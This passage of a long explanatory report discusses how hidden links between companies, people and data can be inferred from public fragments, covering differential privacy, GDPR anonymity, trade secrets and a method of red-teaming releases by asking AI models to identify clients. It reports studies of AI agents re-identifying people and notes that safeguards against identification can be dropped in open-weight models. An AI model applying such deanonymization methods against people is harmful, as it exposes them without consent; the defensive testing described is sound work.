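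Encryption avoids this problem because the intended reader has a key and the eavesdropper doesn't. The engineering firm's portfolio has no key, so a potential customer sees the same information as a burglar.

Dwork and Naor concede that their attacker is "arguably contrived", since a helper who knows the secret could just reveal it. They conclude more narrowly that "the obstacle is usefulness itself". Hints like the one about Terry Gross are more ordinary than the coded message. For example, the firm might publish the average cooling load of its cold stores, and a former employee might once have remarked that a certain supermarket's store needs half a megawatt more than average. The theorem doesn't imply that such a coincidence is likely, but it does mean that the firm can't honestly promise that a useful drawing is safe whatever anyone else knows.

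### What differential privacy promises instead

Dwork replaced the impossible promise with a relative one. A release should be almost as likely to come out the same way whether or not any one person's record is in the data. A randomised procedure *K* is ε-differentially private if, for all data sets *D*₁ and *D*₂ that differ in at most one record, and for every set *S* of possible outputs,

Pr[*K*(*D*₁) ∈ *S*] ≤ e^ε × Pr[*K*(*D*₂) ∈ *S*]

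The number ε (epsilon) limits how much evidence any output can give about a single record. If an attacker thinks a certain store is equally likely to be in the data or not, the output can multiply those odds by at most e^ε. For a count, the usual way to achieve this is to add random noise whose average size is 1/ε.

| ε | Odds change by at most | Belief can rise from 50% to at most | Average error in a count |
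|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 times | 52.5% | 10 |
| 1 | 2.7 times | 73.1% | 1 |
| 5 | 148 times | 99.3% | 0.2 |

Brännvall, Forsgren and colleagues (2026), in *Model Weights, Airlocks and Sandboxes*, know of no data protection authority that has said which values of ε are small enough. ε limits only each record's own contribution, so even a very small value does not hide Terry Gross's height from someone who has the hint. A small ε does ensure that she loses almost nothing by taking part in the survey.

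The guarantee holds whatever the attacker knows, and the error it introduces matters little when the data contain many records. If 1,800 of the country's 5,000 cold stores use ammonia, an average error of 10 barely affects the published figure. The same error would make a count of the firm's twenty drawings useless.

Differential privacy is no use for releasing a single drawing. The data set then has only one record, so the published result would have to be almost as likely if the firm had started from a completely different design. At ε = 0.1, the procedure would have to be nearly as likely to produce a given drawing of a cold store when its input was a school boiler room. Similarly, when Li and colleagues randomly changed words in interviews, no useful content survived at the strongest setting. Huang and colleagues also describe differential privacy as difficult to turn into a decision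 about whether to release an individual document.

The method can protect links when the publisher wants to release only statistics about them. Dwork mentions a network whose general properties someone wants to publish without revealing any single connection. The firm could treat each client-site pairing as a record and publish roughly how many of its projects are in each region, but these counts would do little to advertise its drawings.

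### No free lunch

Differential privacy protects one record at a time, so although it seems to avoid assumptions about the attacker, it can leave a link recoverable when records reveal things about each other. Suppose a supermarket chain is known to use the same refrigerant in all fifty of its cold stores. A researcher publishes the number that use ammonia, with noise for ε = 0.1, a strict setting. The true answer is either 0 or 50, but the noise averages only 10 in size because it is scaled to hide a single store, whose removal would change the count by at most one. A reader who guesses "all" when the published figure is above 25 and "none" when it is below will be right about every store roughly 96 per cent of the time.

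The formal guarantee still holds, and arguably no store was exposed by its own record, because the reader would have learned the same from the other 49. But this does little to help the chain. Dwork shows that the limit for a group of *c* records is e^(ε*c*), which is 148 for fifty stores at ε = 0.1. She expects the guarantee to weaken as groups grow, because the purpose is to publish facts about large groups. The researcher could protect the whole chain as a single unit, but this would take about fifty times as much noise. The average error would then be 500, which would seriously distort even the national count of 1,800.

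Daniel Kifer and Ashwin Machanavajjhala proved in 2011 that no one can guarantee both privacy and any usefulness without assumptions about how the data arose and what the attacker already knows. Machanavajjhala (2012), a set of lecture slides, presents this result as the "no free lunch" theorem. Differential privacy's guarantee about a single record is sound, but treating it as a guarantee about everything a reader might infer requires an assumption about how the records are related.

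Later researchers have tried to account for the relationships between records. *Differential Privacy is Vulnerable to Correlated Data* presents a version called dependent differential privacy, which Mittal developed with Changchang Liu and Supriyo Chakraborty. Someone still has to work out how the records depend on one another, which is a large task for company data. Firms standardise equipment, reuse designs and buy from the same suppliers, so their records are probably more alike than those of unrelated people.

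### Why protection wears away

The firm can know what it has released, but the auxiliary information keeps growing even if the firm publishes nothing more. Suppose it publishes the drawing when no public source gives the completion dates of the country's cold stores, and 31 wrong sites remain possible. Three years later, the government puts building completion dates online, and the number falls to three. Then a subcontractor mentions the region in an advertisement, and there may be no wrong sites left.

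In the notation of conditional entropy, if *A*₁ is what outsiders can look up today and *A*₂ is the same material plus whatever has appeared since, then

H(*L* | *R*, *A*₂) ≤ H(*L* | *R*, *A*₁)

Extra information never raises uncertainty on average, though a particular fact can, for example by showing that an earlier clue was wrong. Outside information can also disappear, but a publisher can't rely on that when other people may have kept copies.

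Narayanan and colleagues contrast this with software, where a company can issue a fix for a security hole and customers have good reason to install it. People who have downloaded a data set have no reason to replace it with a version that is safer for somebody else but no more useful to them. Likewise, a trade magazine's readers won't return their copies just because the firm has changed its mind about publishing a drawing.

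They also criticise forecasts of risk that depend on what attackers are likely to know. For a contest to predict patients' future health, Khaled El Emam and colleagues estimated the probability of re-identifying someone in the insurance claims at 0.84 per cent, assuming, among other things, that an attacker would not know the order of the claims. Narayanan assumed instead that the attacker knew the year of each visit, and found that up to 12.5 per cent of the patients were vulnerable. In 2014 the US government published detailed data on 2012 payments to doctors under Medicare, its health insurance programme for older people. These payments were later than the contest data, and large databases for identifying the patients did not seem to be available. But a similar release covering the years of the contest data could have made matching much easier, and El Emam could not have known whether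 there would be one.

Methods of attack also improve. A person would need about ten working weeks to measure the roofs of all 5,000 cold stores on satellite images, at five minutes each. A model that did the measuring would remove the obscurity that had kept people from using the information. It would not lower the conditional entropy, which already accounts for everything that can be looked up.

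European regulators accept that the likelihood of re-identification typically rises over time. If it becomes more than insignificant, anonymous data count as personal again, so the EDPB recommends checking periodically. After a check, the firm can remove a page from a website it controls. Brännvall and colleagues point out that a check can't undo the release of a data set or a downloadable model, so any protection has to be in place beforehand. They suggest testing against a stronger attacker than expected, but warn that the resulting margin may cover an attacker with more information or resources and still fail against a better method of attack.

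If the engineering firm's drawing fits 31 wrong sites as well as the right one, it leaves about 5 bits of uncertainty. One clue that fits a tenth of the sites and another that fits a quarter together supply 5.3 bits, more than the drawing leaves. A random link does not weaken this way, because new facts about climate or roofs give no information about a coin toss. It stays protected until someone leaks the record of the toss, which reveals it completely.

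## Does data minimization prevent inference?

Nobody can recall a drawing or data set after release, so a publisher might do better to hold and release less from the start. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) makes this a duty for personal data. Article 5(1)(c) requires such data to be "adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary in relation to the purposes" of their use, a principle called data minimization. *The Data Minimization Principle in Machine Learning* (Ganesh, Shokri and colleagues, 2024) compared six data protection laws, including California's and Brazil's, and found that all of them centrally require an organisation to state a legitimate purpose first and then keep only the data that serves it.

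### One holder and one purpose

A regulator applies this test to one organisation and one purpose at a time. Suppose a woman is being treated at a fertility clinic. The car park operator needs her number plate and arrival times to charge her. Her employer needs the dates of her absences to pay her correctly, and a pharmacy needs a list of her purchases to credit her loyalty points. Each may hold the minimum for its purpose, and none of them knows about the treatment.

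Suppose also that 1 per cent of women of her age in the town are having such treatment. The table shows how much each record should change a reader's estimate of the chance that she is one of them. The numbers are invented, and multiplying them assumes that the records are independent.

| What the reader has seen | How much more common among patients | Probability that she is a patient |
|---|---|---|
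| Nothing | | 1% |
| Absences | 3 times | 3% |
| Purchases | 10 times | 9% |
| Car park records | 20 times | 17% |
| All three | 600 times | 86% |

An inspector who visited all three organisations would find nothing wrong, because none of their files contains the sensitive fact. Minimization still helps, since if the car park deleted its records as soon as she had paid, a reader with the other two organisations' records would reach only 23 per cent. But no organisation has to consider what the others hold when it decides what data is necessary.

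Data minimization works better against a single company that combines everything. In *Schrems v Meta* (2024), the EU Court of Justice ruled that the principle bars a social network from combining and analysing all the personal data it obtains on and off its platform for targeted advertising without limits on time or type. A business that bought the woman's three records would also need its own legal ground for combining them. However, criminals will ignore the GDPR, and its exemption for purely personal activity may cover a former partner who uses an agent to investigate her and tells nobody.

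### How much data does a model need?

The law does not define "necessary" in numbers, so Ganesh and colleagues turned the principle into an optimization problem. They started with a table of people and their attributes, used to train a model that predicts some outcome, and chose which cells to blank out:

minimise the number of cells kept, subject to (loss after training on the kept cells) − (loss after training on all cells) ≤ α

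Loss measures the model's errors, and α is the increase in loss that the organisation will accept. The choice of data can differ from person to person. For example, a lender might need one applicant's job history and another's income.

The best method kept 18.75 per cent of the data on 11,162 customers from a bank's telemarketing campaign, with a 2 per cent drop in accuracy. Keeping 6.25 per cent reduced accuracy by 5 per cent. Most of the data was therefore unnecessary for this purpose, and a regulator could reasonably have told the bank to delete it.

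Ganesh and colleagues then considered an attacker who had stolen the reduced table. In one attack, the thief filled in the blanks using statistical relationships learned from similar public data. In another, the thief matched the rows to outside records about the same people. The researchers concluded that meeting the legal requirement does not necessarily reduce either risk. One reason is that a cell can be unnecessary because other cells already predict it. If customers' ages and jobs largely determine their bank balances, the model doesn't need the balances, but the thief can infer them from the same data.

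The re-identification test favoured the attacker, whose outside records matched the table one to one. But Ganesh and colleagues also found that choosing cells with privacy in mind gave a better balance of privacy and usefulness. Later work has followed them in measuring leakage separately. *SoK* (Staab, Jovanović and colleagues, 2025), a review of the field, built its framework around explicit models of the attacker, and *Only Whats Necessary* (2026), a study of surveillance video, made privacy leakage a criterion alongside usefulness.

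### How much detail does a prompt need?

People who use chatbots face the same choice about their own data. *Operationalizing Data Minimization for Privacy-Preserving LLM Prompting* (Zhou, Mireshghallah and Li, 2025) measured how much personal detail they could leave out of a prompt and still get a good enough answer. It tested 533 prompts containing personal details, made up of 315 everyday chatbot requests and 218 medical or legal exam questions. A program deleted as many of the details as it could, then restored them a little at a time, starting with the least sensitive versions, until the answer was good enough. For exam questions, the model had to be right five times out of five. For everyday requests, GPT-4o judged whether the answer was as good as the answer to the full prompt.

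| Answering model | Details deleted | Made vaguer | Kept | Details deleted in exam questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7% | 8.6% | 5.7% | 97.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 74.8% | 11.2% | 14.0% | 97.2% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters | 69.9% | 12.0% | 18.1% | 91.7% |
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | 19.3% | 11.0% | 69.7% | 32.1% |

All the figures except those in the last column are for everyday requests. Stronger models still worked with far more of the data deleted, so people who use the most capable commercial systems could usually send much less of their data. The exam questions probably overstate how much can be deleted, because Zhou and colleagues kept only those that all nine models could answer reliably, and a patient's name seldom affects a diagnosis.

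Finding the minimum was harder than these figures imply. The program compares its results with the answer to the full prompt, so the model must see everything before the program can determine how much the user could have withheld. When Zhou and colleagues asked models to predict which details they needed, the models mostly shared too much and tended to make details vaguer when they could have deleted them.

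Two other models then tried to recover the missing details from the text of each message. They recovered 2.7 to 7.7 per cent of the deleted details and 5.6 to 14.9 per cent of those made vaguer, depending on the set of prompts. These models had no web search and guessed single details, whereas the agents in AgentDoxx combined facts to find the writer.

Minimization also allows any data the task requires, so a perfectly minimized version of the engineer's question about the ammonia compressors would still include the numbers that identify the building.

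### Solove's argument about inference

Solove (2026) argues in *The AI Inference Problem in Privacy Law* that inference undermines privacy law in two ways. Most privacy laws require organisations to tell people what data they collect, and many rely on people to consent or object. If a company can infer further facts from those data, people lose control over facts the notice did not cover. Many laws also give extra protection to sensitive data, such as data about health or religion. If ordinary data reveal sensitive facts when combined, lawmakers can hardly say which data are sensitive.

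The American retailer Target used purchases such as unscented lotion, cotton balls and vitamins to predict which customers were pregnant. The customers thought they were revealing only that they had bought soap. In *Information Privacy and the Inference Economy*, Solow-Niederman (2022) argues that people can't know which data to protect if apparently irrelevant data can produce such predictions.

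Solove cites a review of 327 studies of inference, and experiments that used Facebook likes to predict political party with 85 per cent accuracy and drug use with 65 per cent. These percentages are less impressive than they sound, because the 2013 study they come from measured how often a model could tell a random member of one group from a random member of the other, where guessing gives 50 per cent. The number of traits that people reveal without realising it supports his argument more than the accuracy of any single prediction does.

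The strongest reply is that the law can regulate the act of inferring, whatever data the company started with. The EU's Court of Justice has moved in this direction. In 2022 it ruled that publishing the name of an official's partner can disclose the official's sexual orientation, and that the stricter rules for sensitive data therefore apply. In 2024 it applied the rules on health data to online orders for medicines that only pharmacies may sell. *Privacy by proxy*, from the IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists, describes how Colorado treats certain algorithmic conclusions as sensitive data and imposes duties to delete and disclose them. Consent is also only one of six legal grounds for using data under the GDPR, so the law does not depend on consent alone.

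Solove anticipates part of this when he argues that privacy laws run into problems whether or not they recognise inferences. If every item that permits a sensitive inference counts as sensitive, a shop would need explicit consent, or some other special justification, to keep a receipt for cotton balls. A regulator can avoid that result by applying the strict rules to the calculation of a pregnancy score but not to the receipt. This seems workable for a company like Target, which set out to make the prediction and has records that a regulator can inspect.

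The reply is weaker when nobody meant to infer anything. The law firm Clark Hill reports that California's privacy regulator has asked how organisations can detect "emergent" inferences, in which a model unexpectedly infers traits it wasn't designed to detect, and when such a prediction becomes personal information. The same difficulty arises with Ko and colleagues' agents, which linked records during ordinary analysis. The reply also fails against a stranger who leaves no records for a regulator to inspect. *Inference, Abuse, and the Limits of Privacy Law* argues in its discussion of data brokers that existing laws regulate data transactions, even though the harm comes from producing knowledge about people.

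### When does data stop being personal?

The GDPR requires minimization only while data count as personal. Under Recital 26, which guides how courts interpret the law, data are anonymous if nobody can identify the person by any means "reasonably likely to be used". Courts and regulators must consider objective factors, including "the costs of and the amount of time required for identification" and the available technology.

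The Court of Justice applied this in *Breyer* (2016), a case about the IP addresses that websites record. A website usually can't tell whose address it has recorded, but the visitor's internet provider can. The Court held that identification would not be reasonably likely if the law prohibited it or if it took disproportionate time, cost and labour. The German authorities that ran the websites had a legal way to get the provider's records, for example after a cyberattack, so the addresses were personal data for them.

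Cheaper investigation changes which data legally count as personal. An insurer that wouldn't pay a professional investigator to identify somebody might pay for an AI agent, since Paleka and colleagues' agent matched professionals at a small fraction of their price. When anonymous data become personal again in this way, the organisation holding them acquires new duties, including minimization.

Recital 26 also raises the question of who must be able to identify the person. The Court of Justice of the EU considered this in September 2025 in *EDPS v SRB*. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU agency that handles failing banks, had asked former shareholders and creditors of Banco Popular for comments on whether they deserved compensation. It replaced their names with random codes and sent comments to the consultancy Deloitte. Only the SRB could connect the codes to names. Several people complained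 that nobody had told them about Deloitte, and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees data protection in EU institutions, agreed with them. A lower court annulled that decision, but the Court of Justice set the annulment aside (*Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P*, 2025).

The Court held that comments relate to their authors because they express personal opinions, but that coded data need not be personal for everybody. The same comments could be personal data for the SRB, which had the key, and anonymous for Deloitte if Deloitte had no reasonable means of identifying the authors. According to Clifford Chance's *Pseudonymized data after EDPS v SRB* (2025), the duty to inform people about the recipients of their data is nevertheless judged from the collecting organisation's position at the time of collection. The SRB therefore could not justify failing to disclose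 Deloitte as a recipient by arguing that Deloitte could not identify the authors. The case arose under the rules for EU institutions, but Baker Botts' *CJEU Clarifies Requirements and Definition of Pseudonymisation* notes that the GDPR contains identical definitions.

This gives decontextualization some legal standing, since removing a link can make data anonymous in the hands of a recipient. But the Court said that the means of identification to consider include cross-checking with other information. An agent may easily find a shareholder who complains about the advice of a particular branch manager in a small town, even without the code. In a 2023 case about vehicle identification numbers, the Court also held that data can be personal for the organisation that shares them if a recipient can identify the person. Anyone who publishes data on the open web shares them with every possible recipient,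 including those most able to identify the person.

In January 2025, before the judgment, the EDPB had taken a stricter position in its draft guidelines on pseudonymisation. Pseudonymisation means processing data so that nobody can attribute them to a person without additional information, such as the SRB's key. Under the draft, such data remain personal even if different people hold the data and the key, as long as somebody could reasonably combine them. The EDPB also recommends defining the group of people who should be unable to link the data to a person, and considering what else they know. The engineering firm would find that difficult to do for a trade magazine's readers.

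### The proposal to change the definition

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed adding a relative definition of personal data to the GDPR as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to many digital laws. According to *Explaining Digital Omnibus* (Rijo, 2026), information would not be personal for an organisation that can't reasonably identify the person behind it. Under the proposal, information would also not become personal for its holder merely because a later recipient could identify someone. This goes further than the Court's rulings. A publisher that can't identify people could release fragments that others could connect with better tools, and could argue that data protection law did not apply.

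The EDPB, the EDPS and national governments objected. On 21 October 2026 the Council of the EU, which represents those governments, agreed a negotiating position that keeps the existing definition, according to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026) adds that the Council wants new wording on pseudonymisation and on when somebody is identifiable, which could still change how courts apply the definition.

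The European Parliament had not yet agreed on a position at that point, and negotiations can't begin until it does. Its members had proposed many changes, and the privacy group noyb analysed more than 1,000 of them in its *Ranking* (2026). On 19 November, a year after the proposal, a coalition of civil-society groups, trade unions, researchers and companies objected that the package would weaken fundamental rights and increase legal uncertainty (LDH, *Un an plus tard, une large coalition lance un appel aux législateurs*, 2026). Until the institutions agree on a text, Recital 26 and the Court's judgments remain the law.

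### How courts have treated aggregation

In *Reporters Committee*, the US Supreme Court recognised that a compiled FBI file could reveal more than the separate records. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), it applied the same idea to data that a company had collected about its customer. Police investigating a series of robberies had obtained 127 days of Timothy Carpenter's phone location records without a warrant, containing 12,898 location points, or about 101 a day.

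The government argued that Carpenter had shared his location with the phone company and so had no reasonable expectation of privacy in the records. By five votes to four, the Court disagreed and required a warrant. Any passer-by could have seen Carpenter at any one place, but the whole record showed how he lived. The Court also observed that phone tracking was far cheaper and easier than older methods, which had limited how many people the police could follow. The government pointed out that the records were imprecise and that its agents had to infer Carpenter's position from them, but the Court replied that inference does not stop something from being a search. That reasoning would apply well to inference by an AI agent, but the constitutional rule restrains only the government, so a private investigator or a data broker doesn't need a warrant.

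European judges have gone further and limited a private aggregator. In 1998 a Spanish newspaper printed notices about a property auction to recover Mario Costeja González's debts. Years later, a Google search for his name still found them. In *Google Spain* (2014), the Court of Justice held that Google may have to remove such results from searches for a person's name, even if the newspaper can lawfully keep the page online. A list of results gives readers a structured profile of facts they could otherwise have connected only with great difficulty.

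The right to delisting is the closest thing in European law to decontextualization after the fact, because it removes a link but leaves the fragments of information in place. It works only when readers search by name. An AI agent that starts from a description, or has memorized the page in training, does not need the removed result. The person must also request delisting, and the search engine can refuse if the public interest in the information is strong enough.

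### What protects a company's link

All these rules protect people. The GDPR does not cover data about companies as such, so neither minimization nor Recital 26 applies to the link between the supermarket chain and its cold store. The site engineer's employment history is personal data, but the rights over it belong to the engineer, not the firm.

Trade-secret law is the main candidate. The EU's 2016 directive protects information that is secret, has commercial value because it is secret, and whose holder has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. Information counts as secret if people who normally deal with that kind of information do not generally know it or have ready access to it "as a body or in the precise configuration and assembly of its components". A combination of public facts can therefore be a trade secret. The engineering firm could argue that the pairing of client and design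 qualifies, especially if a competitor could use it to win the client's next contract.

The protection is much weaker against someone who works out the link. The directive treats independent discovery and the study of a publicly available product as lawful. American federal law excludes reverse engineering and independent derivation from the "improper means" it prohibits. A competitor who matches the drawing to a roof plan in the planning register has probably done nothing wrong, and could argue that the link was never secret. The law is more useful if the competitor bribes an employee or breaks a confidentiality agreement.

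Two American cases show that gathering information from public places can be improper. In 1969, an unknown client hired photographers to photograph from the air a methanol plant that DuPont was building in Texas. The plant had no roof yet, so the pictures could have revealed a secret process. A federal appeals court held in 1970 that the photography was improper, although the aircraft had broken no aviation rules, because DuPont could not reasonably have been expected to roof over a building site. In *Compulife v. Newman* (2020), a program had copied millions of insurance quotes from a free public website. Another appeals court held that the individual quotes were not secret, but that taking so many could amount to taking the secret database behind them, since no human could have collected them by hand.

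*Compulife* is the more promising precedent for a company worried about AI agents, because the court distinguished what one visitor may look up from what a machine can collect. But the quotes came from the company's own database, whereas the engineering firm's fragments come from planning registers, job boards and suppliers that have no obligation to it. DuPont's argument would also be hard to apply to condensers on a finished roof, which anyone can see in a satellite image.

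Cheap AI agents could weaken trade-secret protection in the same way they could weaken legal anonymity. If a competitor's agent can identify the client for a few dollars, a court may decide that the link between client and drawing was already readily accessible to people in the industry. The firm would then have to show that it had done more to protect that link than delete the title block.

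## How can a release be tested, and what does withholding cost?

The engineering firm can test how well it has hidden a link by trying to recover it. The results would help the firm decide what to publish, and a record of them might help persuade a court that it took reasonable steps to keep the link secret. But a record showing that the firm found a leak and published anyway would hurt its case.

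The idea is older than language models. In 1982 the FBI's director, William Webster, published an article about a test called Operation Mosaic. The appeals judge Williams recounted in 2019 that the test concerned seemingly innocuous information the Bureau had released under the Freedom of Information Act.

### A test before publication

Suppose the trade magazine has already printed the drawing of the supermarket chain's cold store, and the firm is about to post the job advertisement that names the town. It could test the advertisement as follows:

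1. Write down the link to protect and the people to protect it from. The link is between the drawing, the chain and the building, and the people are competitors and burglars.
2. Collect the fragments that are already public, including the ones that other people published, such as the planning application, the compressor maker's announcement and engineers' LinkedIn profiles.
3. Give these to several models, with and without web search, and ask each for the five likeliest clients. Keep the right answer out of the instructions.
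4. Add the unpublished advertisement and ask again.
5. Check whether the true client appears in each list, and repeat the test when stronger models or new public records appear.

The collection should include earlier versions of the same document. *Characterizing Mosaicing Inference Risk* (Rollings and Oard, 2025) describes a 1987 message to Colin Powell that the US government released twice with different parts blacked out. One version showed a discussion of restructuring Egypt's debt. The other hid the mention of Egypt but showed a question about whether two American aircraft carriers in the Mediterranean were nuclear-powered. The *Washington Post* had already reported that Egypt had let a nuclear-powered American ship through the Suez Canal for the first time. A reader with all three could work out that officials were discussing debt relief as a way to get permission for more such ships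 to use the canal.

The table shows invented results for the firm, with ten runs for each model.

| Model | True client in the list, without the advertisement | With the advertisement |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial model with web search | 3 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Open-weight model with web search | 2 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Open-weight model without search | 1 of 10 | 2 of 10 |

Five names picked at random from forty clients would include the right one in 12.5 per cent of runs. The chance of this happening at least three times in ten runs is about one in eight. The results in the first column may therefore be luck, but the advertisement clearly helps the models that can search. The firm could replace the town with a region and test again. The whole table takes 60 runs, which would cost between $60 and $240 at the prices Lermen and colleagues paid for their agents.

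Ten runs that fail to identify the client would be weak reassurance, because a model that succeeds 26 per cent of the time still has a 5 per cent chance of failing ten times in a row. It takes about 60 straight failures to rule out a success rate above 5 per cent with the same confidence, and more if the runs resemble one another. The firm should also test an old drawing whose client has since become public, after removing the pages that name the client. If the models can't identify that client either, their failure on the new drawing is weak evidence that it is safe to release.

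The test can also leak information. Sending the draft advertisement to an outside provider discloses it, and an agent's search queries reveal what the agent is looking for. A model that runs on the firm's own computers and uses saved copies of public pages avoids both problems but is a weaker test.

### Deleting one fact at a time

Rollings and Oard ran a similar test on thousands of secrets. They wanted to help officials who review documents before release and must judge what each document reveals when combined with everything already public.

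The researchers took 4,000 questions from HotpotQA, a collection in which each answer requires facts from two Wikipedia paragraphs, and treated each answer as the secret. Each question came with ten paragraphs. They treated one of the two essential paragraphs as the document under review and the other nine as already public. For example, the secret might be that Jack Lemmon won an award for best actor. One paragraph says that he was the lead actor in *The Apartment*, and another says that the film won the award for best lead actor.

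The researchers tested whether four systems could infer the secrets: the language models GPT-4o, from OpenAI, and Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters, from Meta; the specialised question-answering program Beam Retriever; and an older neural network. Whenever a system found the right answer, they deleted each sentence of the reviewed paragraph in turn to see whether any single deletion prevented it from doing so. They then checked whether the deletions chosen with one system also worked against the others.

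| System | Secrets inferred, out of 4,000 | Inferred whichever sentence was missing | Preventable inferences stopped by the best other system's deletions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Retriever | 2,722 | 2,083 | 44.6% |
| GPT-4o | 2,370 | 1,380 | 41.9% |
| Llama 3 | 1,935 | 903 | 44.1% |
| Older neural network | 1,697 | 1,436 | 42.5% |

In about three quarters of the cases Beam Retriever solved, no single deletion stopped it from finding the answer. Sometimes the other nine paragraphs contained enough information to find it, and sometimes either of two sentences in the reviewed paragraph did. The Wikipedia articles were also probably in the language models' training data, so the models may have recalled some answers rather than inferred them.

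The last column matters most to a publisher, who can't know which model an attacker will use. A deletion that defeats the publisher's own model stops a different model in fewer than half of the cases where some single deletion would have worked. The publisher should therefore test with several models and remove whatever any of them relies on.

When GPT-4o was asked which sentence was dangerous, it chose correctly in 54 per cent of the cases where a single deletion could help, which Rollings and Oard found no better than random. Deleting each detail in turn and rerunning the attack takes longer but gives a better answer. The firm could test its drawing this way by removing the date, the roof span and the cooling load one by one.

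Rollings and Oard repeated the experiment on a knowledge graph, a network of facts such as "Jack Lemmon, won, Best Actor". They hid 150 facts, treated a third of the rest as under review, and had three programs that predict missing facts rank each hidden fact among 100 false alternatives. Each hidden fact scored 1 divided by its rank, so one in tenth place scored 1/10. Deleting the most revealing fact under review lowered the strongest program's average score only from 0.395 to 0.383, and the weakest program's from 0.211 to 0.170.

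Of the 150 secrets, all three programs could infer 21 from the public facts alone, and none could infer 46 even with every fact available. No single deletion protected another 35, but deleting one fact could make a difference for the remaining 48. That last group grew to 72 when the researchers chose secrets that clustered around the same people and things. A firm's secrets probably cluster too, since many concern the same few clients, but nobody has run the experiment on company records.

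### What a passed test leaves open

Rollings and Oard offer no guarantee beyond the systems they tried, and they note that future models could change the results. The masked interviews in AgentDoxx, for example, became much easier to attack within fifteen months.

An attacker may also know more than the tester. A competitor who bid for the cold store knows the client, the town and the approximate load, and needs only to recognise the drawing. The firm could give its models what a losing bidder would know, but it would have to guess what a former employee remembers. A release that passes the test can also become identifiable later, when more information is disclosed.

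Rollings and Oard treat the acceptable level of risk as a policy question, because a reviewer who accepted no risk would release nothing. The firm might accept one hit in ten by a competitor but none by a burglar, depending on what each could do with the answer.

### Other ways to protect a link

Publishing nothing would remove only the firm's own fragments. The 21 secrets that every program inferred from public facts would have been exposed even if the reviewers had withheld everything.

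Delaying a release suits a link that matters only for a while. Applied Digital, a company that builds data centres, told North Dakota legislators that a confidentiality agreement there lasted about six weeks while it worked out whether a project was viable, and said the agreement ended once it began applying for permits (Erickson, 2026, *North Dakota governor says data center transparency bill not needed*). A burglar's interest in a cold store does not expire in the same way, and if the firm holds back a drawing for three years, stronger models will be available to analyse it when it is released.

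Giving facts less precisely works when there are few of them, as with birth dates, and badly when there are hundreds, as with a person's movements. Among the 5,000 imaginary cold stores, the drawing's climate, roof span and date matched about three wrong sites. If the firm gave only ranges for these, fitting one site in four, one in five and one in two respectively, 125 wrong sites would match. Unlike removing the client's name, this weakens the evidence in the drawing itself, but it also makes the drawing less informative.

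The firm could also show detailed drawings only to serious customers who sign an agreement. Cases from earlier decades give mixed evidence on controlled access. If AOL had given its search logs only to vetted researchers, reporters would probably not have found Thelma Arnold. But the Massachusetts hospital records did go to researchers, and Sweeney was one of them. Controlled access reduces the number of people who can try to make the link, and gives the publisher someone to hold responsible if it gets out.

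Other measures depend on people other than whoever releases the information. Registers and websites can limit bulk collection, and some American states have begun to restrict requests for public records. Newsroom America, summarising a November 2026 report in *MIT Technology Review*, attributes these restrictions to AI tools and data start-ups that are swamping small government offices. Such limits would hinder someone who wants the plans of all 5,000 cold stores, but would do little against an agent that needs one planning application and one press release. They could also slow down a local reporter. Nobody seems to have measured how many re-identifications they prevent.

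Model providers can train or instruct their systems not to identify people. Such an instruction lowered the average success rate in AgentDoxx more than any edit did, but anyone running an open-weight model can leave it out. Providers probably designed these safeguards mainly to protect people, so a question about who owns a cooling plant may not trigger them.

Legal limits on use take effect after the inference, and only if somebody notices it, so they work better against a company like Target than against a burglar.

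Withholding the link is the cheapest of these measures and the easiest to combine with others. For a firm with an ordinary cold store, the most useful additions are probably blurring the few details the test identifies and showing the rest in private.

### What readers lose

Every detail that identifies a project may also be useful to an honest reader. A customer who wants a cold store needs evidence that the firm has built one, and can't call a client whose name the firm withholds. In interviews, the best defence that kept the text readable removed about a quarter of the useful content.

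Defenders can reply that readers need much less detail than publishers give them. This is convincing when the purpose is narrow and the publisher knows it in advance. For example, a bank could predict its customers' responses almost as well with less than a fifth of its data, and a portfolio may need to show only the size and type of a plant. The argument is less convincing for research, because an engineer investigating compressor failures ten years later may need the exact pressure that the publisher rounded off.

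Withholding can also harm people who never asked for the document. In the dispute over data centres, neighbours want to know which company is behind a site, and that link is hidden from them. According to Quartz (2026), the usual methods of hiding it are shell companies, confidentiality agreements, land options, and intermediaries who negotiate for unnamed buyers. One landowner received an offer of 35 times the 1988 purchase price but could learn the buyer's identity only by signing an agreement.

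Michigan Public's *Tech companies and local officials are covering data center talks in NDAs* (2026) reports that the sociologist Eric Bonds and a colleague found nondisclosure agreements in at least 25 of the 31 Virginia data center projects they surveyed. In Rapides Parish, Louisiana, officials signed agreements with Applied Digital under the code names "Project Lightning" and "Project Pixel", the earliest in December 2024. The state announced the $3.6 billion project in May 2026. At a town hall in June, residents learned that they could not see an environmental study that had found the project's impact negligible.

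Officials and companies defend the practice on several grounds:

- Local governments say they compete with one another for projects and need to negotiate in private, according to News From The States' *Want an AI data center in your city?*
- Susan Bourgeois, who runs Louisiana's economic development agency, argues that the agreements let companies share plans with more officials at an earlier stage.
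- Wes Cummins, Applied Digital's chief executive, says a new site can be information that moves the share price, so an agreement protects officials from accidentally breaking insider-trading rules. But he admits that the agreements feel "sneaky" to people.

These are good reasons for secrecy until the announcement, but they don't explain why the environmental study stayed confidential afterwards. In nearby West Feliciana Parish, officials signed no such agreements for a $10 billion data centre and posted the contracts, land appraisals and water and power terms online. The parish president, Kenny Havard, would accept confidentiality for proprietary information, but not for land sales and tax incentives. One parish can't show how many companies would have gone elsewhere, but it shows that a very large project can proceed in the open.

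Public Citizen, an American consumer group, claims in *The Secret Data Center Buildout* that seven in ten Americans oppose AI data centres in their communities and that the companies know it. If so, secrecy also protects developers from objections, because neighbours can't object in time to a project they don't know about.

Governor Josh Shapiro banned the agreements for Pennsylvania agencies under his control in August 2026. *Executive Order 2026-05* (Pennsylvania Governor's Office, 2026) also requires a public map of proposed projects. From July 2027, each operating data centre must report its address to the state every year, along with the parent company of whoever runs it or uses at least half its capacity. Epoch AI, working from satellite images and permits, often couldn't establish who rented a building. The order doesn't require the annual reports to be made public.

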